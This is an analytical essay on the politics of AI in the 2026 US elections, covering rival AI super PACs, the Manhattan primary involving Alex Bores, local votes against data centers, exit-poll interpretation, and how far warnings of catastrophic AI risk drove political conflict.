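Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one light set of rules. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The super PAC's money comes mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $125 million from these donors in campaign finance filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

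The strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains that the money was also a warning to other politicians. Leading the Future likewise supported friendly candidates in both parties, funding Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It also targeted one opponent as a warning to others.

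Public First, the rival network, appeared a few months later. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart. According to HR NEWS (2026), it wants developers of frontier models to disclose more about their safety practices, supports export controls on advanced chips, and opposes preemption of state laws. It too has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, as well as a bipartisan one. Most of its money passes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors.

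Anthropic has said that it gave this nonprofit $40 million, and Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic prohibited the use of its donations in elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). It therefore did not pay for the network's campaign advertisements. But the restriction matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for staff and lobbying, which would leave more of its other donors' money for elections.

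Both donor networks consist largely of people who invest in AI or work on it. They disagree about how strictly to regulate the technology, but both want it built.

### How much they spent

The groups' own totals are larger than those in the public record. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, when its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS. The filings reached $125 million only later in 2026. By then the group was claiming more than $140 million for the whole network, a figure Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, but outsiders cannot check a nonprofit's figure in the same way. The filings Koltai examined show $24.3 million going from the nonprofit to its three super PACs.

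Adding up every committee's payments can also exaggerate the total. Leading the Future paid out about $52 million, but $40 million went to its own two affiliates. If Think Big receives $1 million and spends it on television, the filings contain $2 million in payments for $1 million in advertising. The safest measure is direct spending to support or oppose particular candidates, which committees must report separately. From those records, Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. His figures for the general election up to 26 October, as given by HR NEWS, are $7.4 million by Leading the Future and $1.1 million by Public First. The total is $59.2 million, about half of the $117 million or more that NDTV Profit attributed to the two networks after the election.

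Some of the difference comes from late spending and from spending on state races, which the FEC does not oversee. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race. The nonprofits' advertising and other costs may explain much of the rest.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal rulebook | Stricter rules, with state laws left in force |
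| Best-known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (not for use in elections); Dario Amodei |
| Direct spending in New York's 12th district, from FEC records | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Direct spending on the general election to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Total after the election, as NDTV Profit gave it | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
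| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The records may also omit the firms that made the advertisements. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had hidden these firms by each sending more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies whose official addresses were mail centers (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

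These sums made the AI networks two of the biggest single-issue groups in the election, but other technology groups and donors spent more. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Most voters who saw the networks' advertisements could not have guessed what the donors wanted. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did the same in Texas, where their videos appealed to support for President Trump on behalf of Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and to opposition to Trump on behalf of Colin Allred, a Democrat.

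The first advertisements from Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, did not mention AI. In December 2025, they introduced Gober as a Trump conservative who would promote American technology investment (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By the following spring, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates in Texas, through advertisements that also did not mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after American Mission or one of its sister committees spent $877,000 on his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such sums (*'I got crushed'*, 2026).

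Generic advertisements about jobs or the president make sense for a donor who wants a grateful member of Congress, because the winner still knows who paid for them. But voters who saw them did not learn that they were helping to decide between a federal rulebook and state laws on AI. The tens of millions of dollars spent therefore did much less to make AI visible as an issue than one would expect from the total.

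### New York's 12th district

The exception was a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June for the seat of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former Palantir data scientist who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He was the only candidate in the country whom Leading the Future had chosen to oppose.

Bores had the most detailed AI program of any candidate described here. Transformer reports that he wanted independent safety tests of frontier models, mandatory reporting, and emergency plans that might include a switch to shut AI down. In April he added a tax on AI use and on shares in the leading companies, to fund direct payments to people who lost work. He thus campaigned on both catastrophic risk and the distribution of AI's profits, although critics of risk language expect the first to crowd out the second.

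Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores without arguing for lighter regulation. It ran advertisements attacking his work at Palantir and the help he had once received from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. In one, it asked whether Bores was the right person to be "shaping AI safety for our kids", which assumes that someone should be. The Public First network spent more than $13 million supporting him and said openly that he deserved election because he had written a law to restrain AI companies. Two smaller groups, one with money from a cryptocurrency executive and one with backing from AI workers, added $5.8 million.

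Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. Both sides have claimed that the money backfired, but too many other factors influenced the race to tell whether it did. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul backed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him and that the backlash lifted him. Betting odds and polls give this some support. On the betting market Kalshi, Bores's estimated chance of winning rose from 10 percent in November 2025 to 31 percent on the eve of the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, so Bores's gain came from the rest of the field, and he never became the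 favorite. In polls, Bores trailed by nine points in April and was within four in May, but his supporters were also spending heavily in that period.

The result is even weaker evidence of what Manhattan's Democrats thought of AI regulation, because a voter who wanted strict rules could reasonably have chosen either man. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a national moratorium on building data centers and wanted insurance for workers whose wages fell. In his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either AI company's allies on "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

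The race changed donors' behavior. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days around the primary. Its organizers attributed this to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and in October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

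### The November results

Both networks spent very little on the general election. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. He concludes that they had realized how unpopular AI had become. A simpler possible reason is that most districts are safe for one party, so the primary is often the real contest and a donor has more influence there. But Sledge may also be right, because Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank in late October, and a group that had planned to be a kingmaker would probably have spent more of it.

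Leading the Future succeeded in 41 of 48 races, though NDTV Profit noted that two of the 48 were still undecided. Public First succeeded in 10 of 17 and lost its most expensive race. Comparing these rates is nearly meaningless because neither measures how many candidates would have lost without the money. A group that gave only to incumbents without serious opponents would win almost every time without affecting the results, and many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and had little record on AI.

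Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law, in that state's 8th district. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, write that Rutinel made his support for regulating AI central to his campaign. Both men had seen such measures vetoed or weakened in their home states. Their wins show that candidates with a record of regulating AI could win in a good year for Democrats, but not that the record won them votes. Wiener in particular ran in a city where Democrats win easily.

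Public First also helped two incumbents with established roles in AI policy. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary after the network spent more than $1.6 million. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, and a Public First committee spent more than $950,000 on her before her primary. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected that the spending had more to do with old-fashioned politics than with AI, since Stewart preceded her in Congress.

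Leading the Future and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent over $4 million in the last weeks of the campaign supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican from South Carolina. This was Leading the Future's largest late spending effort, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Some of the candidates the group helped elect may also disappoint it. After the election McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, endorsed state regulation of AI, which the group exists to prevent. The donors may still benefit, because blocking a federal law takes fewer allies than passing one. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

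The conflict that AI money brought into the election was largely between factions of the AI industry rather than between the parties. By July Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to the tracker Citation Needed, and the $8 million it had spent on opposition was all against one Democrat. Public First also supported candidates of both parties.

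### Data centers on the ballot

Public opposition to data centers did far more to put AI before voters. In polls that Desjardins and Anderson cite, the share of Americans opposed rose from 49 percent in early 2026 to 61 percent that summer. They also discuss a Washington Post analysis, which found that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites and that data centers made up by far the largest share of the AI policies there. The Post's reporter saw no settled party line yet, although Democrats had led the push for restrictions.

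In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans (The Conversation, 2026). The 24-point gap between the parties is larger than the gap on extinction risk in that autumn's ABC poll. The survey included at most a few hundred Republicans, too few to be sure from it alone that a majority of them were opposed, but exit polls later found that most were.

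The researchers also asked people to give their reasons in their own words.

| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as the use of water | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only about one person in eight gave AI itself as a reason for objecting. One of those who did wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to what the pause campaigners asked for in 2023. Most of the others would presumably object to any large, noisy building that used as much water and power.

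On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. They rejected only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures included bans, moratoriums, limits on energy use and nonbinding votes.

Other counts differ slightly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two defeats for opponents of data centers, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. What to count is partly a matter of judgment. The Conversation, for example, includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. The same article mentions an outright ban in Ohio, but the votes there were local and there was no statewide ban.

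Local campaigns won 40 of 41 votes, which shows they could win nearly everywhere they tried, including in Republican areas of Ohio if the survey's figures held there. But people organize ballot measures where they are already angry, often because a developer has proposed something nearby, so the results don't show how the rest of the country would have voted.

### Texas and Ohio

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers also won statewide races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had declared in 2025 that the state would be the epicenter of AI development. Abbott paused new permits in August 2026, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake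 had helped defeat two years earlier, returned to the Senate by beating Jon Husted. Brown's allies blamed Husted's loss on his votes for data center tax breaks, and the Republicans' own Senate committee had called the issue an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

Most of these accounts come from people who would like them to be true. Democrats won almost everywhere in November, including in races where data centers hardly came up, so many of these candidates would have won on another platform. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks Abbott might have done better with an earlier and stronger moratorium, but found it hard to believe that this would have saved him.

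There were also counterexamples. Donalds won in Florida after rejecting a yearlong moratorium. In a Republican primary in Utah, a state legislator attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge data center that a television personality wanted to build there. Moore won without opposing the project, though he said local people should have a say over its water.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. This may be the hardest finding for the backlash theory to explain. Reason argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to try a new issue. A comparison of raw results can't distinguish between these explanations or show that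 the advertisements hurt any candidate.

In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This could be because the issue changed how people planned to vote, or because people who had already decided to vote Democratic then adopted the party's view of data centers.

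### What the exit poll asked

In the exit poll that NBC News published, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Many commentators relied on these two figures after the election. CNN published the same figures, and CBS News reported that more than half of voters had called the issue a major factor.

NBC, CNN, CBS, ABC, Fox News, MS Now and the Associated Press all used a single poll by the research firm SSRS, so their reports do not independently confirm one another (SSRS, 2026). Under the methods SSRS published for the previous year's edition, the news organizations write the questionnaire together and each may put its own name on the results (SSRS, 2025). The poll itself is a good one. It covered tens of thousands of voters, with a margin of error of 0.6 points for the full sample according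 to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

The 56 percent figure also means less than it seems to, because respondents rated each issue separately and could call every one a major factor. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to choose the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS put data centers and AI under "emerging issues". In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Reason magazine argues that this is still a large increase on 2024, when hardly anyone would have named them, and that anger about electricity prices was part of the anger about the cost of living.

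The poll's main weakness as evidence of what arguments about AI risk achieved is its wording. Accounts differ on whether the question was about "AI and data centers" or "AI data centers". The first wording combines two subjects, while the second covers only the buildings. Voters could have answered "crucial" because their electricity bills had doubled, because they expected a chatbot to take their jobs, or because they had read about the July break-in at Hugging Face and feared a catastrophe. The poll counts all of them together. It would also count a construction worker who wants a data center built nearby, because the question measured how much the issue mattered to voters, not which side they took.

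A better test would ask voters about each subject separately and why it mattered to them. The exit poll did include separate questions on attitudes, and two-thirds of voters said that AI would do more harm than good to society. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters with this view also opposed a local data center, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Some people may therefore have opposed data centers because they feared AI. Steinhauser argued this, describing data centers as a symbol of people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. That is plausible, but a fight over a noisy data center could also have given people a worse opinion of AI.

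The evidence suggests that everyday concerns moved voters more than fear of extinction did. Three in four voters in the exit poll opposed a data center in their community, far more than the share of Americans who see a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll. Local grievances reached people whom three years of warnings had not. But Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, combined the two kinds of concern in his victory speech. He said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that the AI they are creating risks human extinction, using the industry's warning to make an argument about wealth and power.

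### The new Democratic majorities

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They still won't be able to regulate AI alone, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, which means winning over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

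Most of the actions Democrats have announced are investigations, which need neither the president's signature nor 60 Senate votes. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about how much paper the subpoenas would take. Besides the companies' safety disclosures, Lau and colleagues list planned inquiries into federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, the industry's ties to the White House and the data center boom. Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and how the administration approved sales of the company's advanced chips to China. Several of these inquiries concern corruption and national security, which Congress has long investigated, though here they involve AI companies. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both chambers on AI.

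Plans for legislation are less definite. Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal standards for generative AI. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wants the majority to prioritize protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Shortly before the election, House progressives introduced a resolution against any public bailout of AI companies if the investment boom collapses. It is one of the few proposals from Congress about who should bear the industry's losses, but it mainly states a position and lapses when the old Congress ends.

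State governments may act sooner. Democrats took six governorships from the Republicans and will hold 30, their first majority of governors since 2011. They also gained full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general enforce many of the state laws that the Trump administration has tried to override.

Hinojosa's promised moratorium could have the most direct effect on how quickly companies expand. GLJ Research, cited by the Free Press Journal, estimates that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. She may need the legislature for a full moratorium, but Abbott's pause suggests that a governor can at least delay permits. Developers could respond by building in other states.

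## What the cases share, and how far risk arguments caused the conflict

AI became more visible in all six cases, and new groups joined the dispute in nearly all of them. The cases differed much more in who opposed whom and in what choices were at stake.

| Case | Visibility | Who joined | Main dividing lines | Choices in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to pause AI | Brief attention in 2023, much more in 2026 | Scientists, small protest groups, later AI employees and executives | Campaigners against companies; later, several company heads against the president | Whether to build AI, then mostly how fast |
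| SB 1047 and later laws | High in the industry and the state capital, low among voters | Companies, scientists, a youth group, an actors' union | Among Democrats; between companies | Liability and dangerous releases, then mostly disclosure |
| Federal preemption | Grew from an overlooked clause to a 99–1 Senate vote | Governors, attorneys general, state legislators, children's advocates | States against Washington; among Republicans | Which government may regulate AI, if any |
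| Republican and Democratic opinion | Concern rose until 2023, then leveled off | The public, mostly as survey respondents | Small party gaps on risk, larger ones on trust | Pace and safety rules, as pollsters posed them |
| Agent incidents of 2026 | High in Washington, though most people in one set of focus groups had not heard of the break-in | Members of Congress, regulators, courts, outside evaluators | Members of both parties against the White House and the House speaker | Binding rules or voluntary promises |
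| 2026 elections | High, mainly because of data centers | Donors, candidates, voters, local residents | Between industry factions; residents against developers; increasingly between parties | Whether to build data centers, seldom whether to build AI |

The disputes seldom split people mainly by party. AI companies disagreed with one another over rules for developers, and Republican governors disagreed with a Republican president over preemption because it would have taken power from the states.

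The people making the boldest demands rarely had the power to carry them out. Pause campaigners questioned whether anyone should build more powerful AI, but no legislature came close to halting development. Voters in Ohio towns did have power, but only over whether a company could put up a building.

California's bills influenced the fight over preemption, which in turn attracted campaign money, so the cases are not independent. All six are also issues that drew attention. They can therefore show how particular conflicts began, but not how often a warning about AI leads to one.

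### Four possible causes

People may have started to fight over AI because of warnings about catastrophe, because AI affected their bills, jobs and children, because party leaders told them what to think, or because the industry's spending angered them. Each explanation predicts a different order of events and different language from the people involved.

| Main cause | Who would move first, and when | What people would talk about |
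|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Scientists and safety groups, before any local or personal harm | Weapons, loss of control, extinction |
| Material grievances | Residents, workers and parents, where and when the harm occurs | Electricity, jobs, children |
| Cues from party leaders | Politicians, with each party's voters following their own leaders | Party labels and loyalties |
| Industry spending | Donors, with resistance strongest where they spend most | The donors and their money |

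More than one explanation can be right, and one cause can lead to another. A parent who blames a chatbot for a child's death is also arguing about risk, though not about catastrophic risk.

### Where warnings of catastrophe came first

Warnings of catastrophe started two of the six conflicts. They made up nearly all of the pause campaign and were the main reason for SB 1047, the bill from which California's later law developed.

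The preemption fight was already under way when warnings about catastrophic risk became central to it in 2026. The opponents who defeated the moratorium in 2025 had mostly argued for protecting states' powers, children and artists. In the elections, catastrophic risk was a marginal issue outside one Manhattan primary.

The agent incidents are harder to classify because a break-in, not an argument, set off the dispute. Security staff and the police normally handle computer intrusions, but members of Congress treated this one as a sign that developers could lose control of AI, an idea safety researchers had spent years explaining. Without those warnings, the break-in would probably have led to a narrower debate about cybersecurity.

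News coverage did become more alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news reports about AI from before and after the chatbot's release, grouping words by the kind of situation they describe. Warnings took up a much larger share of coverage after the release, and AI was directly involved in almost 82 percent of them. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more common, though a reader could take these to mean anything from cheating at school to extinction. The comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the scientists' warnings that followed.

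Legislators introduced more AI bills at the same time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the number in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and that state legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a 440 percent increase. The timing fits the idea that warnings about AI risk caused the increase, but the subjects of the bills fit it poorly. The federal bills that passed committee dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. A Senate subcommittee also held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and another on election deepfakes, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

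Later bills were no more focused on catastrophe. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted that year's state AI bills by subject and put 2.9 percent under frontier and foundation models and 5.4 percent under AI safety. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6 percent and employment for 9.6 percent. According to the think tank AEI, a University of Florida project that used different categories put public-sector governance at 20 percent. In 2026 chatbots became the most common subject. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Only three states had laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

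States' official studies of AI show the same priorities. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks mentioned in the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with those in a database of research on AI risk. None mentioned AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, although 48 percent of the research documents did. Three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the research documents. Eight mentioned inequality or worse jobs, and nine mentioned AI that works less well for some groups than for others. Hardly any considered slowing or refusing AI.

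The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the researchers chose the database for its focus on risk and many committees set out mainly to promote growth or improve public services. One report also dates from 2020. Still, officials evidently could spend months studying AI without thinking about extinction.

Counts of bills and reports, however, measure what officials paid attention to, not how hard anyone fought over it. A state can pass a law on how its agencies use chatbots without anyone objecting, whereas the fight over SB 1047 alone involved most of the industry and a former speaker of the House. The few bills on catastrophic risk caused a disproportionate share of the conflict among companies.

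### Electricity, jobs and children

Material grievances explain much better why ordinary voters got involved. Democrats were already winning on these grievances in 2025. According to GZERO Media, Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governor's race that year after campaigning on high utility bills and promising to make data centers "pay their fair share".

The growth in campaign advertising also began too early for the July break-in to explain it. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) uses records from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. The number of ads mentioning data centers in races for Congress and governor rose from a handful in January to 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. The break-in may have contributed to the later increase, but the approaching election would have too. The ads were mainly about tax breaks and electricity bills.

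By the end of October, candidates and outside groups had spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Almost all the ads were negative. When the reporters asked AdImpact for one that openly made the case for data centers, it could not find any.

The geography of the spending only partly supports this explanation. Four states, Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, accounted for about $95 million of the spending. Texas has more planned data centers than any other state but accounted for just over $11 million. Campaigns evidently spent where races were close as well as where people had data centers to oppose. Local anger mattered more in one state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, where residents had rebelled against a planned cluster of data centers and ads about data centers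 cost over $4 million.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) looks at the content of the ads. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, searched television captions and online ad libraries from July to October and found relevant messages in 136 races for Congress or governor. The most common linked the industry to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers or promised to protect children.

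This is weaker evidence than it seems that arguments about catastrophic risk played little part in the conflict. The search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "extinction", "superintelligence" or "catastrophe". The search could have missed an ad about runaway AI that used none of its terms. The group also wanted to show that its own cause wins votes, and it provides no evidence that the ads won any.

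AI was also still a minor subject in congressional TV ads compared with President Trump. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) covers January 2025 to June 2026, before most of the data center ads appeared.

The evidence on children is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the press reported Adam Raine's suicide in August 2025, and state legislators then wrote many more bills about chatbots than about frontier models. Jobs are a partial exception. People consistently tell pollsters that they worry about losing work to AI, but in 2025 and 2026 this worry led to no campaign comparable to the ballot measures on data centers. Workers had no equivalent of a proposed building to vote against.

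### Party leaders followed more often than they led

On several questions, voters moved before their party's leaders or disagreed with them, which suggests that the leaders did not cause the conflict. By 2025, Democrats had become as worried about AI as Republicans, while Hakeem Jeffries was still declining to take a position on preemption. Republican voters mostly opposed preemption even though Trump demanded it.

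The two parties' spending on ads mentioning data centers diverged late in the campaign. From January to August, NPR counted about $22 million in spending by supporters of Republican candidates and $21 million by supporters of Democrats, on ads that made largely the same argument. For the general election, Otterbein and Thompson report that Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million. The two counts cover different races and periods, so the change may be smaller than it looks. More than half of the Republican spending in NPR's count was in Georgia, which could also have made the parties look more alike than they were. Still, the figures suggest that Democratic campaigns took over an issue that was already popular.

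Trump seems to have influenced which conflicts the states chose. Tech Policy Press (2026) finds that the AI laws states enacted in 2026 dealt more with child safety, data centers and consumer protection than those of 2025 and had more bipartisan support, and it suggests that federal preemption efforts contributed. Trump had promised in December to spare child-safety laws, so state legislators who wanted to avoid a fight with the federal government had a reason to write them. But Tech Policy Press found no simple partisan pattern in which states the pressure affected, and legislators had plenty of other reasons to protect children.

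Party leaders may matter more from now on. Their signals probably help explain why Republicans and Democrats diverged in their trust of AI companies and federal regulators, but that divergence is separate from how the conflict began.

### Money came after the first bills

Industry donors were reacting to legislators, and their spending came too late to have caused the early conflicts. Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium and a year after California's legislature passed SB 1047. By the time the group's first candidate ads appeared that December, Meta had also launched a super PAC, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to Gold.

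The money itself then became an issue. Tech Oversight found an ad that attacked Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support. Alex Bores and his allies similarly campaigned on the industry's attacks on him. Spending provoked resistance mainly when voters could see who was paying and why, and the resistance was not strongest where donors spent the most. Donors spent large sums in Texas primaries without much public argument about AI, probably because the ads did not mention it.

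Warnings of catastrophe also had an indirect effect through these donors. The warnings led legislators to write bills on frontier models, which gave the industry something specific to oppose. Leading the Future chose Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its one target. Manhattan voters who were angry about tech money were therefore reacting indirectly to an argument about catastrophic risk, even if they had never thought about it. The industry would probably have sought preemption without these warnings, because it objected to many kinds of state law, but it would have been much less likely to spend $8 million against Bores.

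### Outside the United States

The best evidence from other countries concerns AI's effects on work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain and 17 EU members. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to select the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and to record whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what they proposed. The model's relevance classifications matched a human coder's in 97.8 percent of 538 test cases.

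AI remained a small subject, but the search found it in a growing share of speeches, from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of those speeches connected with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Parties raised AI and work at similar rates but said very different things about it.

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches, although some speeches described it as both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. Job and income loss made up 53.1 percent of the content about threats.

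| Proposed response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI and support for its adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for people who lose out | 2.3% |

The American pattern holds only partly in these parliaments. The left was more worried about AI than the right, as Democrats have recently become in the United States. But American populists such as Josh Hawley have broken with their party's leaders to demand stricter rules, while radical-right parties elsewhere mostly sided with the business-friendly right. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more optimistic about AI than opposition parties, after accounting for ideology. Democrats' loss of confidence in federal regulation after 2024 is consistent with this finding.

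The study cannot test the role of catastrophic risk. Chueri and Törnberg kept only speeches that connected AI with work, which excluded nearly three-quarters of those their search found. That would have removed most warnings of extinction or bioweapons. The data also end before the July break-in.

Voters' opinions may follow party lines in Europe too. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and of the US Democrats were more likely than others to favor moderating AI for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. The paper suggests that these supporters take cues from their parties, but they could equally have chosen parties that share their views.

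Large majorities in the European Parliament have continued to approve AI measures. Members passed a general resolution on AI in 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022)). In June 2023 they adopted their version of the AI Act by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. In 2026 they passed a resolution on AI and trade by 527 to 62, with 59 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026)).

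Such final votes can hide real disputes. Just before the 2023 vote, the center-right European People's Party tried and failed to let police use real-time biometric tracking, according to The European Conservative. That dispute was about surveillance, even though leading scientists and executives had signed the statement on extinction only weeks earlier.

Research on how Europeans argued over the law is at an early stage. Crum's *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act* proposes to compare coverage in German, French, Dutch and Irish newspapers, and leaves open whether the law reflects the concerns prominent in those countries. The parliamentary study offers limited evidence on Britain, such as a Labour speaker in 2025 who acknowledged that AI would displace workers and emphasized free training. Evidence is still lacking on whether warnings of catastrophe have divided British or European parties.

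## What the cases imply for the depoliticization critique

Critics of risk language argue that it takes choices about AI out of politics. Readers who accept all the evidence from the six cases could still disagree about whether the critics are right, because they might define politics differently. They could defend at least five positions.

### More conflict after the warnings

The simplest position is that events have refuted the critique as a claim about the effects of warning of catastrophe. If such warnings reduced political conflict, the California bill that grew most directly out of them should have passed quietly. Instead, companies, scientists and senior Democrats fought one another over it.

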